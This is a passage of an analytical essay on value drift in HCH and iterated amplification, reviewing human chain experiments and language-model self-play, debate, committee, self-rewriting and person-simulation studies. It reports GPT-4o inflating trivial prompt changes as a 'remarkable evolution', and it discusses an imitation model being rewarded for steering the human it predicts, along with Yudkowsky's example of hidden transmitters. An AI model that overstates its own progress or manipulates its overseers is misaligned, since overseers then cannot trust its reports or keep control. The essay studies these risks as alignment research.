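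Hardy, Thompson and colleagues, in *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks* (2023), isolated the effect of the range of opinions that people see. Their participants looked at 100 blue and green dots for one second and said which colour was more common. Everyone earned money for correct answers. Some also earned money for every dot of one colour, whatever they answered. This gave them no reason to lie, but it made them tend to see more of that colour. The experiment ran in eight waves of eight people. In some groups, participants saw how many people in the previous wave had chosen the more popular answer.

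Participants with the colour bonus chose their rewarded colour 56.2% of the time when they worked alone and 61.8% of the time when they saw the previous wave's answers. Accuracy also rose, from 60.8% to 64.6%. Hardy and colleagues attribute both changes to participants taking earlier answers at face value, without allowing for the bias behind them. Because accuracy and bias rose together, someone testing for drift who measured only accuracy would have concluded that passing on answers was an improvement.

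Another experiment, with 2,464 people, tested a remedy. A program estimated each participant's bias and gave more weight to answers that were rarer in the group than in the wider population. For example, a participant might see that six of eight people had chosen green when seven actually had. This reduced the amplification and kept the gain in accuracy.

Hugh's copies are as like-minded as a group can be. They might polarize less than the Colorado residents at first, because they all start with the same arguments and have nothing new to tell each other. But over the following days they will find new arguments, probably more of them on the side they already favour. The remedy also works only if the group contains some variety, so, like voting, it could not remove a bias that every copy shares.

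*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* also suggests that discussion magnifies whatever the participants bring to it. It offers the intuition that debate between two AI systems would help a judge who is good enough to follow corrections, but would make a judge below some threshold more biased. If this applies to HCH, the choice of Hugh matters even more than the length of the chain.

### How close the experiments come to HCH

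| Setting | Length | Do participants share a mind? | What passes between them | Facts or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak HCH with ten levels | 9 handovers from bottom to top | Yes, all are copies of one person | A question and an answer | Both |
| Moving light (MacNeil and Sherif) | 8 generations after the confederates left | No | Spoken estimates | A perception |
| Learning a curve | 9 people | No | 50 pairs of bar lengths | Facts |
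| Villages (Woźniak and colleagues) | 10 people | No, but they share a group label | Two percentages for each of 21 traits | Facts, with loyalty to a group |
| Coloured dots (Hardy and colleagues) | 8 waves | No, but some share a paid bias | A count of earlier answers | Facts, with a preference |
| Relay | Up to 41 people | No | Notes and code | Facts |
| Film reviews (Ought) | 2 levels | No | Claims and short quotations | Facts about a text |
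| Colorado groups | One discussion | No, but they have similar politics | Conversation | Both |
| Deliberative polls | Often a weekend | No | Conversation and briefing material | Both |

The chain experiments that most tightly controlled what people passed on dealt with facts, while the groups that discussed values did not work in a chain. None of the studies in the table had people work with copies of themselves.

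Griffiths, Christian and Kalish, in *Using category structures to test iterated learning*, used a method in which a participant's answers on one trial determine what that participant or another person sees on the next. When the answers go back to the same person, the chain is closer to one made of copies of Hugh, although that person can remember earlier trials and a fresh copy of Hugh could not.

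Using different people probably makes these chains noisier than a chain of copies would be, because individuals differ. It also means that only biases people share can push every chain the same way. In a chain of copies of Hugh, his personal biases would also push in the same direction at every step. Such a chain should therefore drift more steadily than these experiments suggest, towards Hugh's own leanings and any quirks in how he writes things down.

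Short chains are enough to reveal a pull of this kind, because most of the movement in the curve and light experiments happened within ten generations. But short chains are unlikely to reveal rare events. If a trap argument appeared at one handover in 1,000, it would turn up in nearly every chain of 10,000 people. An experiment the size of the curve study, with 288 participants, would have only about a 25% chance of including it even once.

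## What have long exchanges between language models shown?

Language models can work with copies of themselves, unlike the people in the chain experiments. A researcher can connect two copies of one model, or have a model revise its own notes a hundred times, for very little money. Nobody has yet run such an experiment with a simulation of a particular person, and few runs have lasted more than a few dozen steps. Still, these experiments are the closest anyone has come to observing a long artificial deliberation.

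### Two copies of Claude

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports how the company tested the model. Some of the tests were self-play conversations, in which two copies of the model talk to each other with no human taking part. These conversations tended to end in what Anthropic called the "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarizes conversations between copies of a language model. In more than 90% of them, the copies began by discussing philosophy, then thanked each other, and ended up exchanging symbols from a tiny vocabulary. According to Rodriguez, who interviewed the Anthropic researcher Kyle Fish, the late stages included Sanskrit terms, spiritual emojis and pages containing only full stops. Even conversations that began with hostility could end this way.

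The leading explanation, as the interviewer put it to Bowman and Fish in *Claude Finds God*, is a feedback loop in which each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's friendliness. If every message were 10% warmer than the last, four messages would raise the warmth by 46%, which a casual reader might miss, and thirty would multiply it by about 17. Ko and Geiping say that researchers still understand the phenomenon poorly.

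A conversation can settle somewhere because each reply makes the next one likely, whatever the speakers care about. Two polite people can keep saying "after you" at a door although neither wants to be there. So the pattern doesn't show that Claude values bliss, and it would be a mistake to infer Hugh's values directly from where a chain of Hughs ended up.

Later models settled on other topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarizes tests from the system card that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The company ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of seven models, telling them in various wordings that they could act freely. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Claude Opus 4 (about 35%). For Claude Opus 4.6 it was performativity (about 46%), and for Claude Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself (about 50%).

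The 35% for Opus 4 is the share of a topic, while the earlier 90% is the share of conversations that went through a sequence of phases, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The comparison between models is more informative. The most common subject changed from one Anthropic model to another within about a year, so the bliss seems to come from how Anthropic trained a particular model and not to be something that any two conversing models would reach.

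### Debates between models

Ko and Geiping ran a more controlled experiment on 20 controversial social and policy topics. On each topic, they gave one model reasons to support a statement and another model reasons to oppose it, then had the two argue for 20 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 got only ten turns because of the cost. The debaters were sometimes copies of one model and sometimes different models.

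To compare the endings, Ko and Geiping used a program that turns each reply into a list of 384 numbers, with similar replies getting similar lists. They then subtracted the average for the topic, so what remains depends more on how a model talks than on the subject. Debates between copies of one model started in a region that all the models shared, then moved towards a region particular to that model. This also happened when both copies were neutral discussants. Selected debates that they ran three times with different random seeds ended in comparable places.

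Ko and Geiping gave each model a separation score. The score is the average squared distance between the model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, divided by the average squared distance of the model's endpoints from their own centre. They treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation, and the scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

This is too generous. If D is the distance between the two centres, the average squared distance between the two sets of endpoints is always W(A) + W(B) + D². The score is therefore

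1 + (W(B) + D²) / W(A),

which is above 1 for any two models. Two models with the same centre and the same spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The repeated runs and the neutral discussions are better evidence that each model has its own resting place.

A second model, acting as a judge, also rated the style of each reply from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out for remarks about the conversation itself, averaging 0.331 when it debated a copy of itself, while Qwen 3.5 averaged 0.116. Anthropic found the same habit in Claude Haiku 4.5 in free conversations, so the habit probably comes from the model rather than from either test. Nemotron's copies scored 0.837 for agreement and only 0.028 for rebuttal, even though they had opposite sides to defend.

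Opinions behaved differently from style. Ko and Geiping had each model rate its own position from 1 to 5 after every turn. When the models had no side to defend, each settled at its own level. Grok 4.1, for example, stayed on the supportive side, and Claude Haiku stayed below the midpoint. Unlike the like-minded groups in Colorado, the models did not become steadily more extreme. When different models debated, some moved towards neutrality, GPT models assigned to oppose a statement sometimes came to support it, and Grok kept a strong position throughout.

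Different models also influenced each other's style, but unequally. Across 17 pairs, two models ended on average 23.6% closer together than when each talked to itself. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, and GPT-4.1 nano about 67%. The models also moved sideways from the line between their usual endpoints, typically by about 80% of that line's length. Adding other people to a chain of Hughs might likewise take it somewhere that neither he nor they would have gone alone.

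### Repeating a single operation

Some experiments repeat a single operation instead of running a conversation. Ko and Geiping cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which models repeatedly paraphrased a text, each time starting from the previous paraphrase. The text settled into alternating between two versions, so the final version depended on whether the chain had an odd or even number of steps. This is harmless if both versions mean the same thing to a reader, but that is hard to judge in notes on a moral question.

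When developers repeatedly train language models on text that earlier models wrote, the text loses variety and gradually degrades, a process called *model collapse*. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* describes an experiment with two open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, over ten generations. In each generation, the model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Only the text passed from one generation to the next, as in a chain of copies of Hugh.

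The researchers tracked compositionality, meaning how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. It rose for three generations, reaching 0.47, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. To check that the early rise didn't come only from cleaning up messy starting text, they began again with artificially regular text. This time it rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. If they had stopped after three generations, they would have concluded that repetition improves the text.

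The researchers prevented the decline by having a larger model outside the chain score how well each passage communicated, then training on only the best 70%. Passages scored well if a reader could answer questions from them, their claims were consistent with each other, and their meaning survived a summary. Keeping a random 70% did not preserve the structure.

Yudkowsky complained that amplification has no such outside test. A chain of Hughs could use part of this test by giving a fresh copy the notes and checking whether he can explain how the argument goes. In the five-day chain, that would have exposed the fourth copy's deleted working, but it would not have shown whether the argument was good.

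### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In the experiments so far, nobody asked the models to preserve or improve anything. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, came closer to deliberate reflection by having six models revise their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt. It drafted a new version, tried it in test conversations, and either adopted it or declared that no further change was worthwhile. When it adopted a version, it left its successor a message about what had changed and why.

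Stroganov ran each model three times under each of three instructions, for a total of 54 runs. Under one instruction, the model could do whatever it liked. Under another, it had to make itself happier, and under the third, it had to make itself better by any definition it chose. Most runs had a limit of 20 versions, but he let one run of GPT-4o continue to 101.

Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of all six models. They were there in the first version and still there in the run with 101 versions. GPT-4o rarely used the word "honest", but it wrote about accuracy and transparency. No model wrote itself a goal of deceiving or manipulating people, or of gaining power.

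Stroganov also compared the final versions. He listed the kinds of value each one mentioned, and for each pair of texts he divided the number of kinds they shared by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.59 for two runs of the same model and 0.48 for runs of different models, a modest gap but far too large to be chance. He also asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting. Each model's final versions were closer to its own answers than to any other model's.

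A chain whose members share a prior should behave roughly this way, returning to what its members were already inclined to say. The survival of honesty is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that the text preserved it, because the same trained model wrote every version and could have put honesty back whenever it went missing. To test whether the text preserved anything, someone would have to alter a version halfway through a run and see whether later versions kept the change.

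Stroganov also tracked four groups of words, for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty, and in 22 of the 54 runs at least one group disappeared from a later version of the prompt. In one of its attempts to become happier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut a 269-word prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The model tested this version and detected no loss. That may be right, because Claude's training makes it helpful whether or not the prompt mentions helpfulness. A reader without that training would get very little guidance from the eight words.

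Asking models to become happier changed the content most. Users appeared in 99% of the versions that models wrote to improve themselves but in only 31% of those they wrote to become happier. GPT-4o began one run by noting that an AI doesn't feel emotions as humans do. By the tenth version it had stopped mentioning that it was an AI, and by the end it was writing about joy in the dance of existence. This resembles Claude's spiritual bliss, although here one model was editing a document with nobody replying.

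Gemini 3 Pro kept returning to descriptions of itself that it had already rejected. In one run it called itself a Weaver, then decided that a tapestry is dead because it cannot grow, and became a Gardener. It replaced the Gardener with a Resonator because the Gardener had too much responsibility, and the Resonator with a Prism because the Resonator was too heavy. The Weaver and the others came back every four or five versions. Each change had a reason that sounded sensible at the time. A copy of Hugh who read only the latest notes could make the same kind of mistake, replacing a view for a good reason without knowing that the chain had already rejected the replacement.

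Stroganov also tested whether the new versions were better. He generated one answer under the old version and one under the new to a question the model had used in its own testing, then had the model choose between them without telling it which was which. He counted a choice only if it stayed the same when he swapped the order of the answers.

| Model | Runs that the model ended itself (of 9) | Average final version | Drafts it rejected | New version better / worse / no clear difference |
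|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 72% | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 3.0 | 68% | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 12.6 | 18% | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 13.7 | 16% | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 17.7 | 44% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 18.0 | 4% | 0 / 0 / 20 |

In its long run, GPT-4o adopted nearly every draft and described the changes in glowing terms, but none of the 20 versions that Stroganov tested made a detectable difference to its answers. The averages count only those 20. To justify version 50, GPT-4o wrote of a "remarkable evolution", but it had mostly swapped adjectives, such as "Enhanced" for "Unbounded". Even for the Claude models, which stopped early, most of the wins came from the first version they wrote. Of their six later changes, two were better, two were worse and two made no clear difference.

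Stroganov ran a text search for mentions of chance variation or repeated tests in 631 notes where models explained or evaluated their changes, and read every match. He found no case in which a model considered that a single test conversation might have gone well by luck. The record of a long process of reflection can therefore show steady progress when there was none, so it is not evidence that progress occurred.

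The main limitation is that Stroganov measured which values the prompts mention, not how the models behave. The stated values survived, but a model can keep the word "honesty" through a hundred revisions and still mislead people.

### Committees and small changes of wording

Committees of models have to reach a decision, so it is easier to see whether repetition changes the outcome. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had five copies of a model discuss a policy question for 20 rounds and choose one of three options. They used 12 questions on subjects such as immigration, health and climate. In each round, every copy wrote an argument and stated how strongly it favoured each option.

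Their main experiment tests the effect of harmless rewording. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and removed every source of randomness, so that running the same discussion twice gave the same transcript. They then varied the description of each question, using 20 versions, including ten paraphrases and nine that differed from the original only in formatting. They checked by hand that every version kept the same facts, numbers and options.

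The discussions still drifted apart, and the committee often recommended a different option. Shimao and colleagues define a question's fragility as one minus the share of wordings that lead to the most common recommendation. A fragility of 0.60 means that only 40% of the wordings lead to that recommendation. The maximum is 0.65, because with three options and 20 wordings, one option must win at least seven times.

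Some of this variation was present before any discussion. Committee members who judged the question once, without talking, also gave different answers when the wording changed, but usually less often than the committees that deliberated, particularly on the most fragile questions. So discussion usually magnified the effect of the wording.

Shimao and colleagues also tested commercial models through their developers' servers. They set the temperature to 0, which should make a model choose the most likely word every time, and ran the same committee 20 times with the same text. The runs differed anyway. To measure how fast they separated, the researchers calculated the average distance between the committees' preferences after t rounds, D(t), and fitted

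D(t) ≈ D(3) · e^(λ(t − 3))

over rounds 3 to 20. A positive λ means that the gap grows by a constant percentage each round. The table shows λ for one question about health, along with the growth that it implies.

| Committee | λ | Rounds for the gap to double | Growth from round 3 to round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five copies of one model, no roles | 0.022 | 31 | 1.5 times |
| Five copies of one model, with roles | 0.054 | 13 | 2.5 times |
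| Five different models, no roles | 0.095 | 7 | 5.0 times |
| Five different models, with roles | 0.052 | 13 | 2.4 times |

The mixed committee without roles was the least predictable of the four, even though mixing models is the usual remedy for shared errors. Assigning roles made mixed committees steadier but made committees of identical models less steady. In committees with roles, the chair often increased the divergence most. The chair's job was to combine what the others said, which is also the job of every Hugh above the bottom level of a tree.

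The researchers reduced the divergence by shortening the committee's memory. When members could see only the last three arguments instead of the last 15, λ fell on all four questions they tested. This is a problem for a chain of deliberation, because passing the reasons along with the conclusion protects the chain from losing what it has learned, but reusing earlier arguments seems to be one way that small accidents grow.

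### One word at a time

In a follow-up, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) looked for the moment at which two discussions separate. They had the same kind of committee discuss how to finance a health system, again with all randomness removed. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by scoring each possible token and, in this experiment, choosing the one with the highest score. The highest score is sometimes far above the second highest and sometimes nearly equal to it.

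Shimao and Khern-am-nuai perturbed the model's internal state while it was choosing a token, then checked whether its text changed within the next ten tokens. When the top two candidate tokens were close, the text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8%). When the top candidate was far ahead, the text did not change in any of 2,560 trials. Some perturbations were very large. Without the two largest sizes, the text changed in 142 of 3,840 trials where the top two candidates were close, and still never changed where the top candidate was far ahead.

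They then followed 15 of the changed texts to the end of the discussion, and the wording stayed different from the original in all 15. In four, the committee's preferences or decision changed, and three ended with a different final decision. The researchers selected these cases, so three in 15 is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. The results do show that a single close choice between two words can change what a committee recommends.

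The experiment didn't compare the committee with a single model writing alone, so it can't show that discussion makes the problem worse. It does add a mechanism. A committee can repeat a run exactly and still depend on a choice that could easily have gone the other way, because exact repetition proves only that the program is the same each time.

### A pull that the discussion doesn't show

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, report a result that should make deliberation more predictable. They gave three copies of a model a list of symptoms and had each assign probabilities to possible diseases. The copies were arranged in a ring and revised their estimates over five rounds, each seeing one neighbour's previous answer.

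Suppose that members only ever move towards each other's opinions. Then no one's probability for a disease can rise above the highest probability that someone gave it at the start. But in some discussions it did. In one, three copies of Llama-3.1-70B began at about 60% for COVID, which was the right answer, and ended at 93%. Pokharel and Dantu suggest that each member also has a hidden anchor, a belief that keeps pulling on its opinion whatever its neighbour says. If xᵢ(k) is the opinion of member i after k rounds, xⱼ(k) is the neighbour's opinion and bᵢ is the anchor, then

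xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) − α(xᵢ(k) − xⱼ(k)) − βᵢ(xᵢ(k) − bᵢ).

α is the strength of the neighbour's influence, and βᵢ is the strength of the anchor. This is the model of gradual drift with a second person added. The average β over members and runs was between 0.34 and 0.36 for all three language models tested. If the members agreed and had the same anchor, a β of 0.34 would shrink their distance from it to about an eighth of its starting value in five rounds.

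Final opinions lay inside the region marked out by the fitted anchors in 60% to 74% of runs, depending on the model. Pokharel and Dantu fitted the anchors to the same discussions whose endings they were checking, so this result doesn't show that anchors found in advance could predict roughly where a deliberation would finish. In a stricter test, they fitted the anchors on some runs and predicted the changes of opinion in another. For Llama, the anchors explained 44% of the variation in those changes, compared with about 5% for simpler rules. For Qwen3-32B the anchors did no better than the simpler rules, and for gpt-oss-20b they did much worse.

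So the good evidence of a hidden pull is limited to one model on one task with ten cases, as Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge. The pull also did not lead towards the right diagnosis. Llama had the clearest anchors but was right in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other two models.

### Stable habits and unpredictable decisions

These results can look contradictory because models return to the same style, stated values and perhaps hidden beliefs, yet a trivial rewording can change what a committee of them decides.

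The two findings are compatible because a decision shows only which side of a threshold a view falls on. In the earlier model of gradual drift, a moral view is a position on a scale from 0 to 100. Assume that a weak pull keeps the view near its resting place with a spread of 7.1 points, and that Hugh will support a ban on cages if the view ends above 50. If the resting place is 70, the chain supports the ban 99.8% of the time. If it is 52, the chain supports the ban only 61% of the time, and two chains that start from the same notes reach opposite decisions nearly half the time. The pull is equally strong in both cases, and the notes would look very similar from one run to the next.

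This accounts for unpredictable decisions on close questions, but not for gaps that grow from round to round, as they did in the committees of Shimao and colleagues. The strange attractors of chaos theory could offer an explanation, because two paths on one stay within the same region while they move apart inside it. A committee might similarly keep arguing in the same manner without ever repeating the order of its arguments. Shimao and colleagues say that they haven't demonstrated chaos. No one has measured the style, the stated values and the decisions in the same set of runs, so the reconciliation is plausible but untested.

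The broad values that survived Stroganov's rewriting also leave most decisions open. Someone who cares about honesty, clarity and curiosity could favour any of the three health systems the committee was discussing. Two chains that answer a question differently can both be faithful to Hugh if his values don't settle it, and in that case the difference isn't value drift. If his values do settle it, at least one chain has gone wrong. The committee experiments can't distinguish these cases, because the questions had no right answer and the committees weren't representing anyone.

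### From models to copies of a person

We probably can't learn anything about Hugh from the particular themes that models settle on, such as spiritual bliss and the conversation itself, because these come from training and changed when the training changed. But copies of Hugh should still bring out their shared dispositions in each other, as copies of a model do. Two real people would eventually stop thanking each other because they got bored or had to leave. A fresh copy of Hugh wouldn't get bored, because every theme is new to him, however often the chain has repeated it.

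Sensitivity to wording is a problem for using HCH to define enlightened judgment. The definition was attractive because a program has a definite output. The committees built on Qwen also had a definite output, but it could depend on how the question was formatted. If a simulation of Hugh behaved like that, his enlightened judgment about hens would be well defined but partly accidental. One way to reduce this problem is to define his judgment as the whole spread of answers across many reasonable wordings. An AI acting on a 61% result could then treat it as a close call.

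This may affect a tree less than a chain. If gaps grew as quickly at each handover as they did in each committee round on the health question, the nine handovers in a ten-level tree would multiply a small difference by between 1.2 and 2.3. In a chain of a thousand handovers, the gap would reach its maximum long before the end. The calculation is only a rough guide, because committee members all read a shared transcript, while copies in weak HCH see only a question and the replies to it.

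Hugh also has advantages over these models. He gets a day to think, while a committee member writes a short argument, and he can write in his notes that he nearly decided the other way. The strictest experiments used a small model, far from the strongest available in 2026, and it is unclear whether better models would be steadier. The committees of stronger commercial models were not perfectly steady, but those tests measured how much identical runs differ, not how the models respond to a new wording.

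## Does imperfect imitation of the human make drift worse?

HCH is defined with exact copies of Hugh, which nobody can build. A developer would instead have to train a model to predict what Hugh writes and use it in his place. Every copy in the tree or chain would be the same model, so they would all differ slightly from Hugh, probably in the same way. How much this matters depends on the kind of difference and on how it changes as the model consults itself thousands of times.

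### Slightly less clever, or hard to tell apart

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky was most interested in the idea that an exact imitation of a person has exactly the person's properties. Training an AI to earn a high score gives no such assurance. In his example, developers want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily test whether a program does this, but not whether it also does something else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. A trustworthy programmer would not hide a transmitter in the code, so an exact imitation of that programmer wouldn't either, even if nobody has defined trustworthiness.

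Yudkowsky then argued that how fast the guarantee weakens as the imitation becomes less exact depends on the kind of error. If the imitation behaves exactly like Paul Christiano but is five IQ points less clever, it will write worse programs, but we can still be fairly sure that it will hide nothing in them. If we know only that a human judge can't tell the imitation from the person, the guarantee is much weaker, because it allows every difference that a judge would miss, including the transmitter.

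The same contrast applies to Hugh's values. An imitation that is a little slower than Hugh may need more days to notice that a newborn baby can't reason, but once it does, it will care about the same things he would. An imitation that fools Hugh's sister over dinner might count a hen's suffering at 3/10 of a person's when Hugh would say 1/10. Hens rarely come up at dinner, so she would probably not notice.

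Yudkowsky also thought that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it takes more skill to play Go so much like the nineteenth-century master Shusaku that a scholar can't tell the difference than to beat him. An AI that could imitate a person this closely would probably be smarter than the person, so developers would have to trust a very powerful AI before they had the scheme meant to make one trustworthy.

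### What Christiano relies on instead

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the Rubik's Cube problem, but he thought perfect imitation was implausible and said his approach doesn't depend on it. He proposed informed oversight, in which a smarter system oversees the one in training, with enough access to its inner workings to tell whether it chose an action for a hidden purpose. For reliability, he also wanted techniques for finding the situations in which a system is most likely to behave badly, or for proving that it won't. He described both as hard problems and said that if either turned out to be impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

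Christiano expected imitations of the human to "mess up all over the place". He aimed to arrange things so that a much less clever imitation would make the system less capable without giving it bad goals. If such an arrangement works, the imitations can be quite poor.

Like his reply to the composition argument, this deals with hidden bad aims better than with value drift. A model that puts hens at 3/10 because most people would has no hidden purpose for an overseer to find; it is just a slightly inaccurate imitation of Hugh. The real Hugh could correct it, but only on the questions he looks at.

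### Imitations of imitations

Iterated amplification imitates a person, then imitates a system made of those imitations. Yudkowsky calls these D-imitations and DD-imitations, where D is the degree of imperfection the scheme allows. Before taking a practical interest in the scheme, he would have to believe, among other things, that both kinds robustly preserve the goodness of the people they copy.

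The errors combine like the constant bias in the model of gradual drift. Suppose each distillation adds one point of error to the assistant's view of hens. If Hugh adopts 90% of the assistant's departure from his own view when he works with it, the error settles at ten points. If he accepts whatever it tells him, the error grows by a point every round. Hugh's own judgment limits the error, but in the trained system a second model does most of the splitting and combining. Where that model replaces Hugh, it pulls the assistant's view towards its approximation of his judgment.

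A small error in imitation can also build up along a chain. Suppose each copy's view is 90% the notes and 10% his own first reaction. Hugh's first reaction is 10 points, his imitation's is 30, and the notes start at 10. The first day moves the notes by only two points, which a test could easily miss. After ten handovers they have moved about 13 points, and after 50 they are at about 30.

Training copies on each other's outputs creates another problem, because it can reward the model for making Hugh predictable. Suppose Hugh would write 1/10 on half of all days and 1/4 on the others if left alone. The best model could then predict his answer correctly only half the time. But if Hugh reads the model's replies before he writes, a model whose replies describe 1/10 as the settled answer might predict him correctly every time. A universal answer, meaning a text that makes its reader return the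 same text, would also earn a perfect score.

Developers can weaken this incentive by giving the model no credit for how one reply affects later predictions, and by using many answers that the real Hugh wrote without its help. Those answers are expensive, so developers will always be tempted to use cheaper ones from earlier models.

### How well can a model simulate a particular person?

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each, on their life stories and opinions about society. They put each transcript into a language model's prompt, told the model to imitate the person, and tested it on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks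 apart. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

| Source of the predicted answer | Match with the person's first answers |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model given age, gender, race and other demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Open model fine-tuned on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
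| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency. By that measure, the simulation based on an interview and survey answers scores 92%. This is less close to a copy than it sounds, because giving everybody the most common answer scores 75% without using any information about individuals.

The simulations did worst on the test that is arguably closest to values. Participants played five games for real money, in which they decided how much to share, when to trust a stranger and whether to cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with the fullest information were off by 0.29 on average when predicting a participant's choice. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again. Richer information didn't help, and the simulated players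 leaned too far towards whatever earned the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when something is at stake.

New questions are also harder to simulate than familiar ones. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built simulations of people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on both the people and their simulations. The simulations' average accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 74.6% for a model given only demographic facts and 62.9% for random answers. Across participants, the correlation between a person's answer and their simulation's averaged 0.20.

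Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain why high accuracy and weak correlation go together. They split each answer into the average person's answer and the individual's departure from it. To measure how much of the departure is noise, they used a dataset in which people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Stable differences made up 61% of the variation in the departures. Most of these differences were specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but likes cilantro less. Models recovered about a tenth of this question-specific variation, while the person's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everybody was more accurate than using the model.

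Fine-tuning on human answers made two models capture less of what was particular to each person, although it made the spread of one model's answers much more human. The table shows a gain from fine-tuning, but the model there had trained on other people's answers to the same questions it was tested on, and a chain of deliberation is supposed to reach questions that nobody has answered. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested whether models can infer personality from a person's writing, also concludes that a low average error is not evidence that a model is simulating an individual.

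Models did better on ten questions about which policies people supported, recovering about a quarter of the stable question-specific part, compared with almost none on the other 29 questions. So a simulation might get Hugh's politics partly right. But if he has an unusual view about hens and never mentioned it to the interviewer, the simulation will probably give him an ordinary one.

### Do simulated people change their minds in the same way?

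Deliberation depends less on people's present opinions than on how they respond to reasons. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Each person read three Reddit comments on each topic and gave their view again. Six models then simulated each participant, using the person's demographic details, personality scores and starting view.

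Five of the six models showed no overall bias in one direction, but they missed individuals' final views by 0.64 to 0.90 of a step on a five-step scale. Simulated people changed their minds more often than real ones, but by smaller amounts, and most models moved them towards neutral positions. The models' rankings of which comments a participant would find convincing were unrelated to the participant's own rankings. A simulation could therefore reach Hugh's conclusion through arguments that wouldn't persuade him. This matters in a long chain because the notes pass on the arguments.

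When the models had to guess the starting view as well, all six failed. Pohl and colleagues infer a risk they call simulation drift. Only the first simulated step can start from the real person's view. Each later step starts from what the simulation produced, which takes it further from the conditions in which it was accurate. They tested only single steps, not a chain.

Experiments with several rounds suggest that simulated people drift towards the model's own leaning. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) had models play Republicans and Democrats debating gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, and rated their attitudes from 0 to 10 as the debate went on. A third participant, told only that it was an American, showed the model's own leaning. Its attitudes hardly changed, while the partisans moved towards them, even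 in debates where the researchers left it out. Pairs of Republicans became more moderate, unlike the like-minded groups in Colorado. The researchers then changed one model's leaning by training it on 2,000 partisan answers that it had written. The characters kept their old background stories, but their attitudes now moved towards the new leaning, which is good evidence that the underlying model causes the drift.

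Those models date from the GPT-3.5 era, but newer ones don't reliably do better. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026), ten characters with firm and opposite views came under pressure from their peers. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash kept the characters in two camps, with final spreads of 0.75 and 0.71. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 abandoned their characters' positions, and their spreads fell to 0.39 and 0.18. Models that are more responsive to reasons may be worse at playing stubborn people.

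Training on human conversations can correct some of this. According to *DEBATE* (2025), the spread of private opinions fell by 0.34 in groups simulated by a small Llama model and by 0.10 in human groups. After the model was fine-tuned on human data, the simulated fall was 0.06. This is closer to how human groups behave, but it is little evidence of whether each simulated member still resembles a particular person.

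### Persona drift and the Assistant Axis

A model can also slip out of character altogether, which researchers call persona drift. To study this, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, each play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a prophet. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it writes, and averaged them for each character. They then subtracted the average over all the characters from the average for the model's ordinary helpful manner. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how much the model is behaving as its usual self.

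Other models then played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The three models stayed near their usual persona when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. The drift came mainly from the user's latest message, which predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply.

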